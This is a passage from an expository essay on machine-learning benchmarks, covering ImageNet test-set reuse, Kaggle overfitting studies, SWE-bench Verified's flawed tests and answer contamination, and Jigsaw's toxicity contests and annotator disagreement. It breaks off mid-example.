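To check, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85 per cent for the original ImageNet pictures and 81 per cent for the supposedly matched ones. Recht and colleagues had measured the matched set as slightly easier. Correcting for this bias reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). Engstrom and colleagues also reran the matching on the original data with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the uncorrected drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy estimates were the cause.

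The remaining 3.6 points include the effects of any other differences between the two sets as well as adaptive overfitting, so about ten years of reuse probably did little damage. It's also fair to conclude that an accuracy of 83 per cent depended partly on which pictures somebody had chosen to include.

### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

Researchers can use Kaggle's records without rebuilding a dataset, because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into public and private parts. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They treated the private score as an estimate of true performance, since competitors got no feedback from it until the contest ended.

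They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, at three levels of strictness. First, they plotted every submission's public score against its private one. In all but one contest, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. If teams had mostly been fitting the public items, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising.

Some gaps appeared among the top tenth of submissions, whose builders had the most reason to exploit the leaderboard. In a contest to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, public scores were about one point too high. In a speech recognition contest they were about one point too low, which overfitting cannot explain.

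For the strictest comparison, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the four biggest contests, and most common among the top submissions. This suggests overfitting, but with nearly 200,000 test items even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many competitors used the same software. They conclude that mild overfitting probably occurred in some contests, mostly with an effect below one percentage point. One contest drew 35,000 submissions and showed no large effect.

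Five of the accuracy contests had larger average gaps. In one, about robots recognising surfaces, the organisers had not divided the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test items, but these were brain recordings from only seven people, which made the effective sample much smaller. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had between 90 and 209 items. With 90 public items and 1,000 independent entries at 80 per cent accuracy, luck alone could inflate the winner's public score by about 16 points. Roelofs and colleagues set the five aside as faulty contests, partly because the gaps narrowed among the very best submissions, where overfitting should have widened them. They suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. The other 115 contests therefore offer much less reassurance to someone running a contest with a few hundred expensively labelled items.

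Kaggle users more often discuss "shake-up", the change in teams' ranks when the private scores come out. Shake-up is a poor measure of overfitting because ranks can also change by chance. If 200 teams have true accuracies within a tenth of a point of one another, and each score has a standard error of 0.4 points, their order will change substantially on the private data even if no team has adapted to the public scores. In the photo-quality contest, Blum and Hardt compared the public leader with the next nine entries on the private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a statistically significant difference between the leader and only two of the nine. Large rank changes, such as those in a Kaggle contest on toxic comments in 2021–22, are therefore not enough on their own to show overfitting.

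### Why the damage was small

Part of the explanation may be that researchers don't behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. Small fluctuations in score then have little influence on what that person tries next.

The systems are also very similar. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet systems in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. Pairs matched in this way on an average of 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 systems were right on the same 28 per cent of images and wrong on the same 5 per cent.

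Similarity between systems limits overfitting because similar systems tend to get the same items right and wrong. If a test set happens to contain unusually easy pictures, all the scores rise together, so choosing the highest score does little to favour lucky systems. Suppose two equally accurate systems are tested on 10,000 items. If only one of them is right on 38 per cent of the items, chance typically separates their scores by about 0.6 percentage points. If that share is 15 per cent, the typical gap is about 0.4 points. This also helps to explain why rankings are steadier than scores.

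Mania and colleagues calculated how many systems a test set can reliably score when the systems make similar mistakes. With 50,000 images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 systems before the risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point exceeds 5 per cent. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many, and a stronger assumption about how mistakes cluster raises the figure to 100 million. These figures apply to systems chosen without looking at earlier scores. When entries do depend on earlier scores, similarity still helps, but the calculation has to cover every system that competitors might have built if those scores had been different.

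The number of classes also matters, according to work that Mania and colleagues cite. A random guess is right one time in a thousand on ImageNet and half the time in a contest with two labels, so random guessing reveals much less about ImageNet's answer key. Contests to classify comments as toxic or not toxic have only two labels, so they lack this protection.

### Rankings replicate, scores don't

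Recht's new pictures resembled the old ones by design. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it, except in its scale and number of classes. ImageNet's creators had people check every picture, but Salaudeen and Hardt took theirs from a web crawl and chose them only by how closely the surrounding captions matched a class, so many of the labels are wrong. They then trained well-known neural network designs on this dataset from scratch.

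The designs, six by Freiesleben and Zezulka's count, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much as it had there. Six designs can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, although landmark designs from different years, with large gaps between them, are the easiest to keep in order. Recht and colleagues tested finished systems on new pictures, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt found that designs that learned better from ImageNet also learned better from other images.

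Absolute scores don't carry over to new datasets nearly as well. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by searching web captions and found that systems trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. They attribute this to ImageNet's creators choosing pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical views of each object.

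Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, draws on such results in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* to argue that rankings, not scores, are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. A method that beats another will usually still do so on new data, even though its accuracy will no longer be, say, 83 per cent. Voorhees reached much the same conclusion about document search in the 1990s by changing the assessors while keeping the same documents.

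Rankings sometimes fail to carry over to other datasets, even within image recognition. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 sampled network designs on ImageNet and a range of other datasets. The designs ranked in a similar order on many of these datasets, but on three of them some of the best ImageNet designs did very badly. ImageNot matches ImageNet in scale and number of classes, while a dataset from practical work may differ in both.

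Much of the reassuring evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Hardt co-wrote the papers on the Ladder, model similarity, the Kaggle contests and ImageNot, and most of the people who wrote the Kaggle study had also worked on the new test sets. The correction by Engstrom and colleagues, who were mostly at MIT, is valuable partly for this reason. They found a flaw in one of the group's studies, and fixing it lowered the estimate of how much overfitting could have occurred.

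Hardt doesn't extend the thesis to current language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that today's benchmarks are fundamentally broken but repairable. In his own essay, Hardt argues that everyone in the ImageNet years trained on the same published pictures, whereas companies now train on vast crawls of the web, and outsiders don't know what data a model was trained on. A weaker model may win because its training data contained more material like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. Training data may also contain the test questions themselves, a more direct threat that Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count among the hardest problems in evaluating generative AI.

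Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different kind of instability. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads. Now add two weak models that finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A now places first, first and fourth, while B places second, second and first, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular benchmarks in this way, and that the problem gets worse as the tasks become more diverse.

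The last difficulty arises when models become better than the people who grade them. Researchers can use another model to grade the answers, but such judges score models similar to themselves too highly. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with a small set of human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

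### One answer key for both halves

The Kaggle study can detect systems that have memorised the quirks of particular test items, but not systems that have learned the quirks of the people who wrote the labels. This is because the same people, or others following the same instructions, labelled both the public and private test data. If the annotators all equate toxicity with swearing, a detector of swear words will do equally well on both, and the lack of a gap between its scores will wrongly suggest that the contest has no problem.

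Recht and colleagues used new annotators but gave them the original class definitions and nearly the original task. They were trying to reproduce the old answer key's standards, so any fault in those standards would carry over to the new test set.

ImageNet's key does have such a fault, because it allows only one label per picture, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the pictures have several plausible ones. The official contest reduced the problem by allowing a system five guesses. Even so, a system given a picture of a dog in a street could guess two breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, all reasonable, and score nothing if the key named something else.

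Years of splitting, reusing and even rebuilding the test set had not shown how much this mattered. Researchers found out only by making a different answer key. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), annotators reassessed the pictures and could accept more than one label for each. Scores on the old and new keys rose together among the weaker half of the systems tested, but the relationship weakened among the stronger ones. Several systems agreed with the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did, and a system could now lose marks on the old key for a correct answer.

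Random errors in a key matter less for rankings. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which summarises work in Hardt's department, recommends collecting just one label per item even when annotators are unreliable. In the TREC example, where a fifth of the labels were wrong, a true gap of five points between two systems shrank to three. Suppose the organisers can afford 3,000 labels of that quality. If they collect three labels for each of 1,000 items and take a majority vote, the gap shrinks only to about four, but the random variation is about 1.7 times as large as with one label on each of 3,000 items. Labelling more items once each therefore gives a clearer ranking, even though the resulting key has more errors.

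That advice, like the TREC formula, assumes that the errors are random. If annotators disagree because they hold different values, collecting one label per comment hides the disagreement, and the share of comments given each label in the key depends on whom the organisers hired. A second key settled the matter for ImageNet because nearly everyone who sees a photograph of a dog beside a mailbox will agree that both labels fit. It would not do the same here, because the two annotators who disagreed about ridiculing a religion's founder had no such common ground.

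## SWE-bench Verified: a coding leaderboard retired after eighteen months

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and for about a year and a half it was the standard test of how well AI models repair software. In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting scores on the test. One reason was that companies now train language models on much of the public web, which often includes the pages where benchmark organisers find their questions.

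### Repairing a fault and running the tests

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task begins with a real fault report or change request from one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others already passed and are rerun to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass them all.

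The answer key is therefore a set of tests, and two patches with no line in common can both be right. But the projects' developers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works may still fail them. OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and the company kept 500, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wanted a reliable test in part because it uses coding ability to help judge how much risk a model's autonomy poses, as its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.

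The best models solved about half of the tasks in early 2025 and 74.9 per cent by August. Over the next six months the record rose only to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI began to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. One task required a new function named `get_annotation`, but the bug report never mentioned that name, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour beyond what was described. One description mentioned a single mathematical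 bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests checked all three.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that the audit left out. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted the original repairs. Their acceptance is a good reason to trust those repairs, but it doesn't show that the tests are fair to other repairs. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

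If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent. The record was already 80.9 per cent, so the best models were either nearly perfect on the other tasks or passing some of the faulty ones. OpenAI found evidence that models were passing faulty tasks. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the project, Django, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

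To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, with 15 turns per task to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorized. A model that can reproduce a patch when prompted may not have relied on it during the test, so these results establish that the models had been trained on some answers, but not how much this affected their scores.

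Contamination does more damage when the tests are faulty. In the TREC example, system B won because its mistakes matched the errors in the answer key. Similarly, a model that has memorised the original repair will use the function name required to pass the tests, while an equally able model that hasn't memorised it fails. Suppose two models each solve 376 of the 418 tasks in which the audit found no fault. One passes none of the faulty tasks and scores 75.2 per cent. The other passes 31 of them from memory and scores 81.4 per cent. The difference is about as large as the record's whole gain over those six months. Memorisation could have caused that gain, but it need not have, because the earlier record-holder may have memorised many of the same answers.

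OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited those tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent are broken. An AI-assisted review put the share at 27.4 per cent, and a panel of engineers put it at 34.1. By these figures, a model that passed every sound task would still need between 8 and 14 points from broken ones to reach 80.3 per cent. Some of those passes may have been easy, since the engineers found that 9.4 per cent of the tasks had tests that an incomplete repair could pass. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months, and objects that the company has not published its verdicts on individual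 tasks, which outsiders would need to recalculate old scores.

### Ability and preparation

The reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle don't cover this kind of failure. Blum and Hardt's guarantee limits what competitors can learn from the scores a leaderboard returns, but SWE-bench's answers were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. Comparing public and private scores wouldn't help either, because if OpenAI had split the 500 tasks at random, a model could have memorized both halves equally well, leaving no gap between the scores.

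Hardt found that systems trained on the same data keep their rankings when tested on a different dataset. Language models train on different data, so a lead reflects both ability and preparation for the test, and outsiders can't separate the two.

A company can also prepare a model without leaked answers, by training it on thousands of other bugs from GitHub to make it better at this kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from cheating but argue that it distorts comparisons in much the same way. When they gave old and new models the same extra training for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the newer models' apparent advantage over older ones of similar scale disappeared.

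*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this remedy to 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks. The researchers trained every model separately on each benchmark's practice examples, which produced 1,464 trained versions, and tested each version on that benchmark's test questions. Before the training, rankings from different benchmarks agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.52. Afterwards the average was 0.76, and agreement had improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of those pairs in opposite orders before the training and roughly 220 after it.

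This is strong evidence that unequal preparation had distorted the rankings. But the new rankings may not be the ones people need. They compare what Zhang and colleagues call potential, which is how well a model does after training for the task, and this rises with the computing power spent on building the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who plans to use a model as it comes still needs to know how it performs without the extra training. Equal training also would not cancel the advantage of a model that had memorised particular test answers.

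The approach also has practical limits. The 61 models were fairly small, most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and none tested software repair. Some companies don't let outsiders train their commercial models, and many newer benchmarks come without practice examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a method that doesn't need practice examples and reports similar improvements in agreement. However, if the answer key records contested value judgments, the extra training would teach every model to match the key.

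The remedy might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats benchmarking as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, training every model before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality.

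### Would a secret test have lasted longer?

A simpler defence against contamination is to keep the test questions private. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation, the point at which the top models score so alike that a benchmark can no longer separate them. It rates 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated and finds no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, which could be read as evidence that keeping questions private doesn't work.

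But only four of the 60 were private, far too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The study also compared how saturated the benchmarks were at one time, so it can't establish that private ones saturate as fast as public ones. And saturation is a poor sign of contamination, because models that have mastered a task without seeing the answers will saturate a secret test too. Leaked answers could even make a benchmark look less saturated, if some of the top models had seen many more of them than others had. The finding suggests that secrecy alone won't keep a benchmark useful for long, but it does not show that secrecy fails to prevent contamination. Akhtar and colleagues call contamination a well-documented risk, and cite SWE-bench Verified as a case where training exposure influenced scores.

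The count of 29 depends on how they measure saturation. Their index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the error as if a test with n items had only √n. Take a 500-item test on which the first model scores 81 per cent and the fifth 77. The index is 0.90, which is high. With the full 500 items in the formula it would be 0.09, which is low. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changes little with this choice, so comparisons between them are safer than the total. One of their main findings, that larger tests are less saturated, is partly built into the formula. The other is that older benchmarks are more saturated. The share of saturated benchmarks rose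 from 43 per cent among those under two years old to 55 per cent among those over five, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

### Coding ability rose anyway

Another measure suggests that the progress was real. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models, and the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

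In January, METR (2026) had put the horizon's long-run doubling time at about seven months. METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still rising fast but becoming harder to measure. Leaked SWE-bench answers can't explain this much growth on different tasks, so progress continued after the leaderboard had largely stopped measuring it.

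The gains may not extend equally to other kinds of work. Epoch AI also found that AI progress had sped up, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models intensively. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

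Software also has users who can judge a repair without relying on the benchmark's tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them, so some of their refusals were a matter of taste. Even after METR corrected for this, they would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, and others broke other code or didn't fix the fault. The models couldn't revise their work after comments, as human programmers normally do, so the result may understate how useful they are.

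Newer models also did better with the maintainers, though they improved perhaps ten points a year more slowly than on the tests. The maintainers' review can expose a bad test, but it can't detect contamination, because a maintainer would accept a remembered repair as readily as an original one. Testers can detect contamination by using new problems. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra describes, sorts coding problems by date so that testers can pick ones published after a model's training ended. Anyone who distrusted SWE-bench Verified could likewise give a model a bug reported that morning and see whether the repaired program worked.

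## Jigsaw: toxicity contests scored against a majority vote

Nobody can check a toxicity detector this way, because the only evidence that a comment is toxic is how people judge it, and they often disagree. Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies, still ran four Kaggle contests on toxic comments between 2018 and 2022. It hoped competitors would find ways to improve on its existing detector, the Perspective API, a free online service that scores the toxicity of any short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw changed the rules from one contest to the next, at first because its models had an embarrassing fault and later because it began to doubt its answer keys.

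### From single verdicts to comparisons

The first contest, in early 2018, drew more than 4,500 teams. They estimated how likely each comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages was to be toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards a group. Human judges had rated the comments one at a time, without context, and Jigsaw had turned their answers into a yes or no by majority vote.

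The contest did not run smoothly. Part of the test data turned out to be public already, so Jigsaw collected and labelled new comments and extended the deadline by a month. It also replaced the metric, because teams were gaining points by rescaling their probabilities without detecting toxicity any better. The new metric was the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), averaged over the six labels. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, explain it in terms of pairs. Pick one toxic and one harmless comment at random, and let s be the system's score for each. Then

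AUC = P(s(toxic) > s(harmless))

A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

The winning team scored 0.9885 on the private data. *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, written by a competitor whose team finished in the top 1 per cent, reports that a simple linear model scored 0.9821. In every 1,000 pairs, the winner put about 12 in the wrong order and the linear model about 18. The winners combined many neural networks, translated comments into other languages and back to create more training examples, and used their own predictions for the test comments as training data. The linear model treats a comment as a collection of words and largely ignores how they fit together. It can't follow an argument or recognise polite contempt, so its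 high score suggests that vocabulary alone was enough to put most pairs in the right order.

The gain was real in the sense the Kaggle studies tested. For each of the eight models the competitor lists, the public and private scores differed by at most 0.0013, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both.

The second contest, in 2019, addressed a fault that Jigsaw had found in its own models. The models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they had learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with abuse. Jigsaw took the contest's comments from Civil Comments, a platform that had shut down. TensorFlow's *jigsaw unintended bias* lists 1,804,874 training comments and two test sets of 97,320 each. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that between three and ten people rated a typical comment.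 A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said it was.

An overall AUC hardly registers a fault that affects only comments about one group. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained two neural networks on the contest's data and got overall AUCs of 0.927 and 0.930. On comments that mentioned homosexuality, the same two networks scored 0.783 and 0.848. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, had proposed three additional AUCs to expose such differences:

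- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. It falls if the system treats the group's name as an insult.
- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. It falls if the system overlooks attacks on the group.

The contest combined them with the overall AUC. In a slightly simplified version of the formula in *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning* (2023),

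Score = w₀ AUC + w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃

where each M averages one of the three measures over the identity groups and the w's are weights. The top of the table was crowded. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) gives 0.947 for fourth place and 0.942 for 208th.

The bias measures still treat the majority's labels as correct. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the labels are reliable is a significant assumption. If most annotators had marked a reclaimed slur as toxic, a system that did the same would lose nothing on any of the three measures. The contest could show that a system's output differed from the labels unevenly across groups, but not that the labels themselves were unfair to some groups.

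In the third contest, in 2020, teams trained on English comments with yes-or-no labels and had to detect toxicity in Turkish, Portuguese, Russian, French, Italian and Spanish comments, as *Jigsaw Toxic Comment Kaggle* describes. The metric was again AUC, and CLIST lists the third-place score as 0.95.

By the fourth contest, which began in 2021, Jigsaw had rejected the majority vote. In its overview of the contest, Jigsaw said that people set different thresholds for toxicity and agreed with critics that a majority vote "discards meaningful information". It therefore showed raters two comments and asked which was worse. Suppose one rater calls a comment toxic if it reaches 3 on a ten-point scale of nastiness, and another only if it reaches 7. They will disagree about whether a comment at 5 is toxic, but both will say it is worse than a comment at 2.

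Teams scored about 14,000 comments, and Jigsaw graded each team by the average agreement between the resulting order and several hundred thousand judgments by professional raters. In *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022), the competitor who came 40th of 2,302 reports that, in trials before submission, the best neural network scored 0.701 and a simple linear model based on word frequencies scored 0.678.

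These scores are lower than the first contest's 0.98, but the task was harder. AUC uses only pairs with one comment labelled toxic and the other harmless. In the fourth contest, both comments might be mildly rude, or neither might be, in which case people often choose at random. No team could have reached 100 per cent, because raters sometimes put the same pair in opposite orders. If three raters saw every pair and split two to one on half of them, the best possible score would be about 83 per cent.

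### Why the fourth ranking fell apart

The 40th-placed competitor reported that most of the top 50 teams rose more than 1,000 places when Kaggle published the private scores. If the final order had been random, about 55 per cent of the top 50 would have risen that far. The public leaderboard may therefore have predicted the top finishers little better than chance.

One likely cause is that the public leaderboard used only 5 per cent of the test data. If that means about 700 of the 14,000 comments, a score near 70 per cent has a standard error of 1.7 points. This figure is rough, because each comment can appear in many pairs and all the teams were scored on the same pairs. But the 40th-placed competitor's best neural network had beaten the simple linear model by little more than two points, so chance errors of that size could easily change the rankings. The public leaderboard in the second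 contest had used 97,320 comments.

Jigsaw also supplied no training set. Teams built their own from earlier Jigsaw contests and other collections, so their systems had probably learned from more varied material than usual and would have been less alike than the systems whose similarity kept the ImageNet rankings stable. Jigsaw did provide some rated pairs for checking a system, but the 40th-placed competitor got almost opposite results on these and on the leaderboard. Linear models did well on the leaderboard and badly on the rated pairs, while large neural networks did the reverse. The competitor gave the rated pairs three times as much weight as the leaderboard, and added one linear model on the last day as a precaution. This improved the score on the private data slightly, which was enough to gain at least ten places.

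A consistent conflict like this suggests that the public sample favoured a particular kind of system, either by chance or because it contained different material. Anyone who tuned a system to that sample would have made the wrong changes. This is a kind of overfitting, but a larger and more representative public sample would have prevented much of it.

Disagreement among the raters made the ranking less stable by narrowing the gap between the scores of good and mediocre systems. But it can't explain the upheaval by itself, because it affected the public and private data alike.

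### Scoring a detector against individuals

A majority vote gives the same label to a comment that six out of ten people find toxic and to one that all ten do. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) worked out how well a detector would do if every annotator's opinion counted separately. Some raw votes are slips that the annotator would not repeat, so they wanted each person's primary label, the one the person would choose most often if asked about the same comment many times.

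The method begins with people who rated the same comment more than once, which happened often enough in the second contest's data to provide 100,696 repeat ratings. Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability q. Two ratings by that person then conflict only if exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2q(1 − q)

and therefore

q = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

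Gordon and colleagues sorted the comments into 20 bands by the share of annotators who called them toxic, and calculated r for each band. In the band where that share was between 55 and 60 per cent, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so q was 17.6 per cent.

Next, the method removes the slips. If a share p of the votes say "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

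p* = (p − q) / (1 − 2q)

or zero if the result would be negative. This is the formula for random label errors from the TREC example, solved for the opinions behind the noisy labels. A comment with six toxic votes out of ten has a p* of about 65 per cent.

The program then draws ten labels for each comment in these proportions and compares the system's single prediction with each label. On this comment, a system that answers "toxic" agrees with about 65 per cent of people, compared with 35 per cent for "not toxic".

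Gordon and colleagues tried this on a neural network whose design was popular in the second contest. Its AUC was 0.973 against the majority vote and 0.726 against the primary labels. They also tested a hypothetical system that always predicts the majority's verdict. It would score perfectly on an ordinary leaderboard, but its AUC against the primary labels was only 0.734. It caught 49 per cent of the "toxic" labels, so about half of the stable judgments that a comment was toxic were about comments the majority had not labelled toxic.

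Disagreement lowered the imaginary system's score much less on tasks with nearly factual answers. The system matched 99.7 per cent of primary labels for the meanings of ambiguous words and 91.1 per cent for CIFAR-10 pictures. It matched 62.6 per cent for the credibility of news articles, which is more contested.

The figure of 0.73 is a rough estimate. The imaginary system scored 0.81 when slips were estimated another way, by predicting each person's ratings from those of similar people. When Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, it moved the AUC only about a third of the way from the uncorrected figure to the one based on people's most frequent answers.

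Gordon and colleagues describe 0.734 as the best any classifier could achieve, but this is true only of systems that answer yes or no. AUC rewards graded scores, so a system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would do better. Against proposals to use graded scores, Gordon and colleagues argue that a website must eventually either remove a comment or leave it up. Later contests have nevertheless asked systems to predict soft labels, the shares of annotators who give each answer.

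### Whose sense of toxicity?

Stable disagreements are harder to deal with because annotators differ in more than strictness. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) reports two online studies with politically and demographically diverse participants. Conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Raising or lowering these annotators' threshold for toxicity would correct one difference and worsen the other. Asking annotators to compare two comments, as Jigsaw did, doesn't solve the problem either, because they may disagree about which is worse.

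Ratings also differ across countries. Davani, Díaz and colleagues, in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of comments from the first two Jigsaw contests. On average, people in the Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest ratings, while those in Oceania and in a group made up of East Asian countries and Vietnam gave the lowest. Giving half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them.

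*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduces the data, gives examples of comments that most raters in some regions found offensive and most in others did not. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the region covering India and Singapore found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia did not. Raters disagreed more about comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion than about other comments.

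Recruiting equal numbers from every region would capture only a little of this variation. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9 per cent for countries and 0.7 per cent for regions. Part of the individual share may come from how people use a five-point scale, but some of it reflects their moral views. People who cared more about protecting others from harm than was usual in their country tended to give higher ratings. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* similarly found that adjusting a detector's threshold to each person improved its accuracy by 86 per cent, while adjusting it to demographic groups improved it by 22 per cent.

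These results don't measure how often people disagree about ordinary comments. Davani and colleagues chose half of their comments from those likely to divide people, and most of the rest because they mentioned social groups. The raters all read the comments in English and without the surrounding conversation, so some may have understood a comment differently from others. But misunderstanding does not explain why ratings would vary with raters' moral priorities.

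### How a different majority can reverse the ranking

In a hypothetical contest with 1,000 comments, two groups of annotators, P and Q, agree on 900 and disagree on the other 100. Systems A and B each get 810 of the 900 right. On the disputed 100, A gives P's answer 80 times and Q's answer 20 times, while B does the reverse.

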